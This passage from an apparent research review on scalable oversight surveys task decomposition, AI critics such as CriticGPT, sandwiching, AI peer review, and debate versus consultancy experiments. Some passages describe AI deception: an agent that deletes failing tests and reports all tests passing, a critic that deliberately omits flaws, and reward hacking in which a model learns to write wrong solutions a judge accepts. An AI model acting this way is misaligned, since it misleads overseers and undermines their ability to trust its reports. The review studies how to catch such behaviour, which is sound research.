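The Google DeepMind study differs from this one in several ways that could explain why quotations helped there at first. It supplied the evidence itself and showed no verdict to the group that received quotations. Its raters also spent only about four minutes on each sentence, so they had more to gain from someone else's search. No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

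Recchia and colleagues also tried having an AI do the checks. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet split answers into separate facts, searched the web for evidence supporting each one, and then had Claude decide which answer was right. This was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly.

### Why the parts have to be independent and complete

Checking an answer in parts is useful only if the checks can fail independently. Suppose an answer contains a mistake that each of two checks would miss 20% of the time. If the checks fail independently, both will miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both depend on the same faulty source, the mistake will still get through 20% of the time.

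When an AI both splits up a question and answers the parts, the checks are often not independent of the AI. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Gemini was supposed to leave subtasks for people to answer when its confidence was low. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the subtasks itself and left the rater nothing to answer in 86.5% of sessions, so raters were mostly reviewing Gemini's answers. This may be one reason why, across all the tasks, people with subtasks did so much worse than unaided people on the questions Gemini got wrong.

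Computer programs are easier to check in parts, because someone can test one piece without trusting the rest. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) describes a model trained to split AI-written programs into pieces that are easier to check and repair. The pieces helped non-experts supervise the programs and helped GPT-3.5, a weaker model, judge which of GPT-4's programs were correct.

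Splitting a question into parts can also leave out something important. Suppose the bread question had covered the whole city, including restaurants and schools, which buy another 20 million loaves a year. Someone could check every step of the corrected household calculation, find nothing wrong, and still give an answer almost a third too low.

Such an omission may explain a result in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini had unusually low confidence in its answer and had the model split them into subtasks. The model answered the subtasks, passed those where its confidence was below 80% to people, and combined all the answers into a final one. Compared with unaided people, this raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, 18 points on very difficult academic questions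 and 10 points on factual questions that require a web search.

Splitting the problem into subtasks showed no benefit on three tests of whether an AI was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues think the subtasks probably covered what the conversation was about rather than whether the AI was deceiving anyone. Only about 30 of the 191 questions came from these tests, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

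The explanation is plausible, though, because deception often depends on what someone leaves out. An AI agent might report that it fixed a program and that all the remaining tests pass, without mentioning that it deleted the ones that failed. An overseer who splits the report into claims and checks each one will find them all true. To catch the deception, the overseer has to ask what happened to the missing tests, and a list of the report's claims doesn't include that question.

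## Imperfect critiques and unreliable chat assistants in oversight

A critique is an AI-written statement of what is wrong with an output. It can alert an overseer to a problem they would never think to ask about but can confirm in a minute, such as deleted tests. A critic can help even if many of its criticisms are wrong, as long as the overseer can tell which ones are right. It helps much less with the flaws it misses.

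### Why checking a flaw is easier than finding it

To find a bug in a long program, a reviewer has to think about many lines of code and many possible inputs. But if a critic reports that the program crashes on an empty list, the reviewer can check by running it once with that input. If the report is wrong, the same test will show it, and the reviewer will have lost only a minute.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) say one reason to expect AI help to work is that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs". Finding a flaw can even be harder than solving the original problem. Sinha and colleagues (2025), cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that language models often fail to refute subtly wrong programs for problems the models can solve themselves.

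The argument works best for specific criticisms that a reviewer can test. But if a critic warns that a program misuses an obscure code library, a reviewer who doesn't know the library may need an hour to check the claim, or may just take the critic's word for it.

In an invented example, a set of programs contains 100 bugs, and a reviewer working alone finds 40 of them. A critic flags 70 of the bugs and raises 70 false alarms, so half of its flags are wrong. The reviewer can also search for the 30 bugs the critic missed and, at the same 40% rate, finds 12 of them. The table shows how the result depends on what the reviewer does.

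| What the reviewer does | Real bugs reported | False bugs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 40 | 0 |
| Accepts 90% of real flags and 10% of false ones, keeps searching | 75 | 7 |
| Accepts 90% of real flags and 10% of false ones, stops searching | 63 | 7 |
| Accepts every flag, stops searching | 70 | 70 |
| Accepts half of all flags at random, keeps searching | 47 | 35 |
| Accepts half of all flags at random, stops searching | 35 | 35 |

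With a critic that is wrong half the time, the best of these reviewers reports almost twice as many bugs as before. Reviewers who can't tell real flags from false ones benefit much less. If they also stop searching for bugs themselves, they find fewer than they would alone. A reviewer who stops searching has to accept at least 40 of the 70 real flags (57%) to match their unaided score.

In each case, a reviewer who stops searching misses 12 bugs they would otherwise have found, which is a form of over-reliance. Twelve may be too high, because bugs that a critic misses are probably harder than average for people to find too. If the reviewer could find only 10% of them, continuing to search would catch three more bugs, and 27 would get past both the critic and the reviewer.

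### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. In one example, a summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the story takes place in a video game.

The researchers asked paid raters to list as many flaws as they could in summaries of long passages. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to eight critiques that a model had written and ranked by estimated helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a click. Raters with critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They found flaws in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for raters working alone.

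Raters might accept bad critiques, so a longer list of flaws is not necessarily better. To test this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. The same people later judged whether the raters had found it. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them.

The writers of the flawed summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. With help, valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, while the share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed, from 73% to 71%. These figures imply that invalid criticisms also rose, from about 0.23 per summary to about 0.39. So the raters let some invalid criticisms through, but they were about as discriminating as before.

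Even with critiques, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws. The experiment also didn't test deliberately misleading critiques from the model, since only the people who wrote the summaries were trying to deceive the raters.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI researchers tried the method on code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model they trained to criticize code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one, so the researchers would know what a good critique should find. To make the bugs harder to catch, they asked the contractors to check that an existing AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

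Other contractors then reviewed the Python code. They had a median of five years' experience with the language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries and some bugs were difficult.

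In a further condition, contractors started from a review that CriticGPT had already filled in. They could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often deleted comments but less often added any. The researchers compared the resulting reviews on code with bugs that people had caught during ChatGPT's normal training:

- The joint reviews were more complete than those people wrote alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's.
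- They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those people wrote alone.

People therefore improved on CriticGPT mainly by removing false alarms. Their own searching seems to have added little, either because they had stopped looking or because they couldn't find what it had missed.

A critic that raises more problems catches more real bugs but also invents more false ones. McAleese and colleagues adjusted this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest total of a quality score and a bonus for each problem raised. A larger bonus favours longer, more complete critiques with more false alarms. For a given rate of false alarms, people working with CriticGPT produced more complete reviews than CriticGPT did alone at any setting. The researchers don't know which balance would produce the best data for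 training AI.

They also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, someone reviewed the answer together with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless.

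The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers where the critic reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have believed a critique that was wrong. But the result is a realistic example of a useful critic with many false alarms. Although roughly three-quarters of its reports didn't lead to a much lower rating, it directed people to hundreds of errors in data OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT.

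The researchers assumed that catching more errors would lead to better-trained models, because testing this directly would have been too expensive. They note that this assumption could fail if a critic removes some human biases from the ratings but adds consistent biases of its own, which training could then amplify.

### Questioning an unreliable assistant

An overseer can also question an assistant directly instead of reading a critique. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), using a design called sandwiching that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. In this design, the model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then compare the participants' answers with the experts'.

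Participants answered four-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many academic and professional subjects, and from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. They had five minutes for each story question, too little time to read the whole story. They could ask the assistant anything and restart the conversation whenever they liked.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
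|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant, with the best prompting method tested | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with assistant, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant beat both their own unaided scores and the assistant's best score, which meets the definition of complementarity. On exam questions, participants said they got more out of the assistant by asking for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, or by restarting the conversation and asking about each option separately. On story questions, they said it helped to ask for a quotation that contained the answer and then look for it in the text.

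The experiment was small, with results from only four people per task. The researchers recruited five for each but excluded one person from each task who did far better alone than the others and also beat the assistant. They considered these two people too capable for a test of overseers who need help. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which real overseers usually don't, although their scores barely improved during the task.

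The assistant also made people too confident on the exam questions. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, above their accuracy of 75%. On 84 of the 100 questions, the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims, and don't consider the method reliable enough for high-stakes use.

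Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations and proposed a simpler explanation for much of the gain on exam questions: people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer on the rest. Participants sent more messages on average before a wrong answer (5.6) than before a right one (4.5), and the difference was larger in a second dataset from the same research group (5.8 and 3.6). If careful questioning had produced the gain, one might expect longer conversations to lead to better answers.

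This doesn't mean that asking more questions caused mistakes, because people probably ask more when a question is hard. But a simple calculation shows that the proposed strategy could produce a gain of the size Bowman and colleagues found. Suppose people know the answers to some exam questions and guess on the others, with a one-in-four chance of being right. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they instead accept the assistant's answer on the other 57%, and it is right 57.2% of the time there too, their total is:

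0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76

This is almost exactly the 75.4% that people achieved with the assistant. The calculation assumes that people always know when they know the answer, and that the questions they find hard are no harder than the rest for the assistant. Both assumptions are optimistic, so the close match doesn't prove that people used this strategy, but it shows that they could have gained this much without judging whether any of the assistant's answers were right.

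For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%, so people may have done something more useful there. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on these questions. Participants could check the assistant's claims against the story, whereas on the exam questions they had no other source to consult.

Answering the questions one knows and deferring to the assistant on the rest helps less as assistants improve. Under the assumptions above, someone who knows 43% of the answers would score about 18 points higher than an assistant with 57.2% accuracy, but only about 2 points higher than one with 95% accuracy. Recchia and colleagues' participants, most of whom knew little about the questions, did no better than the model's direct answers. Even when the strategy raises the score, the overseer accepts every error the assistant makes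 on questions the overseer can't answer alone.

### AI criticism of scientific papers

A study of scientific peer review tests AI critics on harder material. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI models, which could search the web and read the papers' supplementary files and code.

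The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and important, and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. The table gives averages across papers. "Top-rated" and "lowest-rated" refer to the human reviewers the scientists considered best and worst on each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
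| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored significantly higher than the top-rated human, and the other two models scored about the same as that human. These critics were far more precise than the one in the invented example. However, the researchers limited each AI review to five points, while human reviews averaged about nine. The limit may have raised the AI reviewers' precision by letting them omit weaker points.

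About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of these to be correct, so an editor or author would have gained something by reading an AI review as well as the human ones. But all three AI reviews together made only 46% of the points that human reviewers made, and 59% of those that were correct, significant and well supported. A single AI reviewer covered about as many of a human reviewer's points (27%) as another human did (26%).

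Adding AI reviewers fills the gaps less effectively than adding people. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two different AI reviewers, about 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Part of this difference is because human reviews contain more points and so produce more pairs that don't match. But the AI overlap fits the strongly correlated errors that Spiro found among AI forecasters.

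Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from misunderstanding a subfield's usual methods, losing track of material spread across long papers and supplementary files, or treating minor issues as serious. When a reviewer wrongly says that something is missing from a paper, an editor can often dismiss the complaint by finding the passage, but it takes an expert to notice that a criticism is based on a misunderstanding of a field's standard methods.

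Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that AAAI-26, a major AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. These reviews gave no scores and didn't replace any human reviewers. In a voluntary survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

In a survey of reviewers and the senior committee members who oversaw them, 46.6% of respondents agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. The survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether the AI reviews led to better decisions, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

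### False alarms and omissions

An overseer can check a critic's false alarms, but an omission leaves no claim to check. The overseer may then take the critic's silence as a sign that the work is sound.

Omissions are also harder to measure. In the invented example, a reviewer who checks every flag will learn that half are false, but can't tell from the flags whether the critic missed 30 bugs or 300. One solution is to plant known errors and count how many the critic finds. Biswas and colleagues did this by inserting 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference. Their system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a model given only an instruction to review the paper. The system missed about a quarter of the correctness errors, such as mistakes in the mathematics, and more than half of the errors about a paper's significance.

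The system had already found the error in some of these omissions. The stage that checked significance caught 53% of the errors of that type, but only 45% appeared in the final review. Saunders and colleagues found a related gap, in which models could sometimes recognize that a summary was flawed but not describe the flaw. They saw no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models.

Planted errors may differ from the ones AI systems make naturally, as McAleese and colleagues acknowledge about their inserted bugs. Another way to estimate how many bugs were missed is to have a person search before seeing the critic's flags, then compare the two lists. In the invented example, the reviewer finds 40 bugs, the critic finds 70, and 28 appear on both lists. If the two search independently, the estimated total is 40 × 70 / 28, or 100, which suggests that 18 bugs are on neither list. If they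 tend to miss the same bugs, the true number is higher. Two AI critics would suit this test poorly because they overlap so much.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on what people do when nothing looks wrong. The researchers had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In some tasks, the code had a defect but passed the tests that participants had to run before submitting it. The researchers had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

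Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they didn't. They did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often without looking for anything in particular, such as by asking the agent to check its own work.

In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 of the 71 tasks, and they recognized the problem in 30 of those 35. This supports the argument for critiques, since a critic that suggested the right test could have helped with the step where people most often failed. However, the participants who thought of a good test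 may also have been better at interpreting the result, so others given the same test might have recognized the problem less often.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came immediately after one with failed tests, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. Overall, participants caught hidden defects 39% of the time before seeing a visible failure and 40% of the time after.

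If people do relax this quickly, occasional false alarms might keep an overseer alert, but these studies didn't test that, and too many false alarms would waste time or teach people to ignore the critic. A second AI that argues the other side might point out what the first one left out, whether by accident or on purpose. A misleading critic could deliberately omit the flaws that an overseer is least likely to find alone.

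## One-sided and two-sided argument

An AI that argues for one answer can leave out evidence against it, which a second AI arguing for the opposite answer can supply. In recent experiments with human judges, hearing both sides has helped mainly by stopping people from giving up answers that were already right. How much better this works than hearing one side depends heavily on how often the single adviser is wrong.

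### How consultancy and debate work

Both set-ups start with a question, two possible answers, and a judge who has to work out which one is right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, describe the versions that later experiments have mostly followed:

- **Consultancy.** The researchers pick one of the answers at random and tell a single adviser, the consultant, to defend it. The consultant makes a case, the judge asks questions, and the consultant replies. When the judge has heard enough, they state how likely each answer is to be right.
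- **Debate.** Two advisers each get one of the answers. They write opening statements without seeing each other's, then take turns attacking each other's arguments and answering the judge's questions. The judge again decides when to stop.

The advisers in a debate defend opposing answers, so one of them is always wrong. If debate helps, people judge better even though half of what they read argues for a false answer. In consultancy, the judge has only one adviser, who may be wrong.

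The argument for debate, which dates from 2018, is that refuting a lie should be easier than telling one. Suppose the question is whether a character in a story betrayed a friend. A consultant defending the wrong answer quotes a threat the character made in anger but omits a later scene in which the character protects the friend. A judge who hasn't read the story won't know to ask about that scene, but in a debate the other side can quote it.

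Random assignment makes the consultant wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. Michael and colleagues chose this design to give both set-ups even starting odds and to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model can earn a high rating for an answer that only sounds true.

Most real assistants are right more often than that. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a kind of consultancy. But the model has usually picked the answer itself, which researchers call open consultancy. A judge who always accepts its answer is then right as often as the model is.

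### Debates about a text the judge can't see

The first experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long text write convincing arguments for a right answer and a wrong one. Judges who hadn't read the whole text were no more accurate with the arguments than without them. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments later that year, but judges still did about as well without any arguments.

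Michael and colleagues got a better result with longer debates. Their judges couldn't see the science-fiction story being debated, but the debaters could quote short passages from it, and the display marked genuine quotations. Most participants were students on New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. About half of the judges' errors in consultancy came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence. In debate, almost half came from the honest debater missing a good argument or quotation, which a more skilled debater might have found. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges did equally well in both set-ups.

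With stronger AI debaters, judges again did better after debate than after consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) again hid the story from the judges. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no adviser. The researchers then made the advisers more persuasive by generating many versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. With AI judges, this raised accuracy in debates but lowered it in consultancies.

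Part of the fall in judge accuracy under consultancy follows from how often the consultant is wrong. If the consultant is so persuasive that the judge always agrees, the judge is right 50% of the time when the consultant is right half the time, but would be right 90% of the time if the consultant were. In a debate, both sides become more persuasive together, but the side with the right answer gained more, which supports the idea that the truth is easier to defend.

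It is harder to tell how much these judges gained from the arguments and how much from the quotations, because they couldn't see the story and every genuine quotation gave them information they couldn't otherwise get. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy across many tasks, using weaker AI models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was chosen at random. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the advisers had a text the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the judge could see everything. An overseer is often in the latter position, able to read all of an AI's code but not to understand it fully.

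Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend, as a real assistant would. Recchia and colleagues report that debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy in this setup. Debate made judges more accurate when the AI had chosen the wrong answer and less accurate when it had chosen the right one, so it reduced both the loss (*L*) and the gain (*G*) in the net-gain formula.

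### Reading a case for each answer

Recchia and colleagues tested a simple two-sided display in their first study, in which people who talked with a language model scored 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by copying it. Before the conversation, half of the 192 participants read two arguments by the same model, one for each answer. The researchers hoped this would reduce confirmation bias, as asking people to consider the opposite had done in earlier psychology experiments.

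People who read both arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. But they moved less towards the model's answer, and they were clearly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers found no matching loss on the questions it got right. This is promising, but the researchers hadn't planned to split the accuracy results this way, so the finding needs a new experiment to confirm it.

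Reading both arguments also made people's final probabilities somewhat less accurate overall, probably because it lowered their confidence in a model that was usually right.

Even with this help, participants corrected few of the model's errors. Each saw one question that the model had answered wrong when asked directly, and only 72 of the 192 (37.5%) got it right. Guessing would have gotten about half right. The researchers read all 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had argued for the right answer. In 40 others, the person had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced together the right answer from its replies. So only about one in five participants overcame the model's error by questioning it.

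### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people who already had strong opinions. They asked 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics whether claims from scientific research were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do. Participants gave a first answer, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. The AI advisers could cite reference sources.

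Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The 10-point difference in final accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance, although the sessions aren't fully independent because each person judged several claims.

The small change under consultancy hides two large effects that nearly cancel. The researchers' breakdown makes it possible to calculate them:

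| Sessions | First answers right | Final answers right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant right | 61.9% | 83.9% | +22.0 |
| Consultant wrong | 60.9% | 37.4% | −23.5 |
| All consultancies | 61.4% | 60.0% | −1.3 |
| All debates | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 |

At these rates, a consultant that is right about 52% of the time leaves average accuracy unchanged. One that was right about two-thirds of the time would match debate's gain. At three-quarters, it would exceed that gain, raising accuracy by 0.75 × 22.0 − 0.25 × 23.5, or 10.6 points.

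This calculation assumes that people would respond the same way to a more reliable consultant. They might trust it more, and a model may argue differently for its own mistake than for a falsehood it was told to defend. Still, debate's advantage in this experiment depends on comparing it with an adviser that is wrong far more often than most assistants people use.

Debate's advantage over consultancy was larger among people with mainstream views than among sceptics. People with mainstream views had a final accuracy 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. But debate itself improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The advantage differed because wrong consultants misled people with mainstream views much more, reducing their accuracy from 64% to 29%, compared with a drop from 58% to 47% among sceptics. People who generally trust scientific authorities may also be more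 easily swayed by an AI that cites scientific papers, though the study didn't test this.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) reported a similar experiment on topics most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and nuclear fusion. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Other participants questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements. The advisers had no special text to quote from and relied only on their greater knowledge.

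Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who had a consultant. Only the gain with debate is statistically significant.

This doesn't establish that debate worked better than consultancy, because each test compares a group only with its own earlier answers. For these groups, Carro and colleagues report only one direct comparison between protocols, and it is between two versions of debate. The final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% differ by about 9 points, which could easily be chance in groups this small. The before-and-after changes differ by about 19 points, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. But more than half of those 19 points come from the debate group's lower score before anyone had read an argument.

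The low start is also a problem because someone who guesses between two statements is right half the time, so a group that starts at 41.3% would gain almost 9 points just by guessing the second time. The individual changes suggest that guessing doesn't explain the whole gain. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched, compared with only four of the 38 who started with the right answer. Random switching would have affected both groups at about the same rate.

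Other parts of the experiment give a better estimate of the gain. Another 232 people read the same kind of debates and answered again before discussing them with other people or AI models. Their accuracy rose from 51% to 59%. When they are combined with the original 92, the rise is from 48% to 59%, so the benefit is probably closer to 10 points than to 16, which is fairly close to what Rahman and colleagues found. A firm comparison with consultancy would still need a consultancy group much larger than 80.

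Debate's advantage also has the same source in both studies. The table, calculated from the published results, shows how often people gave up a right first answer and how often they corrected a wrong one.

| Study and set-up | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 15% | 45% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 31% | 46% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 11% | 35% |
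| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% | 41% |

Debate made people much less likely than consultancy did to abandon right answers, but it didn't correct more wrong ones. Presumably, people kept right answers more often in debates because one debater always defended the right answer, whereas a consultant assigned to the wrong answer argued unopposed.

Neither study suggests that the case for the wrong answer was useful in itself. In the COVID-19 experiment, people who heard only a consultant who was right reached 83.9%, compared with 70.1% for people who heard both sides. People who hear both sides seem to give up some accuracy in exchange for protection against hearing only the wrong side. An overseer who can't tell which kind of adviser they have may reasonably accept that trade-off.

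Debate also inflated confidence less than a consultant did. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 with a consultant, although accuracy didn't improve. With debate it rose from 58 to 68. When groups then discussed the debate, their confidence rose again, from 66 to 71, but their accuracy stayed the same.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

AI judges benefited less consistently from the same debates. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so debate had less to add for them than for people.

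*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more specific account of when debate helps. In its version of debate, one AI solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defends its solution. A critic then says whether it agrees, and a weaker AI judge decides whether the solution is correct. Neither the first AI nor the critic is assigned an answer to defend, so the paper compares this setup with open consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the AI that produced the solution.

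The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which counts performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also measured how often judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
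| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking after hearing the critic. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. Elasky and colleagues describe these judges as treating the criticism as testimony to summarize instead of a claim to verify.

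The two conditions held or failed together in every pair, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule. The size of the gain varied with the judge's instructions, and a simpler prompt reduced it from 14.0 points to 7.3 for the largest Qwen model.

The benefit came mostly from catching bad solutions. In the three successful pairs, judges approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while rejecting correct ones about as often. Overseers need this kind of improvement most, since approving a flawed answer during training teaches the model to produce more like it.

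Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. Judges who saw only the opening positions gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant didn't produce the same benefit, so the critic wasn't helping just by giving the judge more to read. For a single judgment on a checkable task, one independent critique seems to help nearly as much as a full debate, with less work. This fits the earlier findings on critiques of summaries and code, in which people had no debate to read.

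### Letting the advisers change their minds

In an ordinary debate, an adviser that realizes it is wrong still has to keep arguing. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, removed this requirement. Two AI advisers that disagree look for the point on which their disagreement turns, and each can then keep its answer or adopt the other's. If they come to agree, the judge will usually accept their answer. The judge's accuracy is then roughly:

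accuracy = share settled on the right answer + share left unsettled × judge's accuracy on those

Suppose the advisers settle on the right answer for 45% of questions and on the wrong one for 20%, and leave 35% unsettled. A judge who can only guess on the unsettled questions would score 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.5, or 62.5%. The same judge would score 50% in a debate, where every disagreement remains unsettled.

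The actual results were similar to this invented example. On very difficult academic questions, AI judges averaged 62.1% with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But the gain comes largely from letting the stronger models decide, so it depends on those models being honest, which Jiang and colleagues assume. If the advisers agree on a wrong answer, the judge loses the opposing case that makes debate a useful safeguard.

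### Debate as a way to train models

Researchers study whether debate helps a judge reach a better verdict, but they also use it to train models, by rewarding them for winning. This training may make the models' arguments more useful to the judge, or it may just make the models better at exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) provides some evidence that competition improves the arguments. It compares models trained to win debates with models trained as consultants, using one consultant for each answer. In the one-turn version, the judge sees one argument for each side in both cases, and neither side can reply. Judges were still more accurate with the models trained to debate.

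In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate prevents reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores without doing the task well. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary set-up, the judge saw only the solution, and the model earned more reward the more often the judge accepted it. In the debate set-up, the same model also played a critic, which earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the right answers but didn't use them for training in either set-up.

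Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, and training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more in practice because, on tasks where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't stop training at the best moment.

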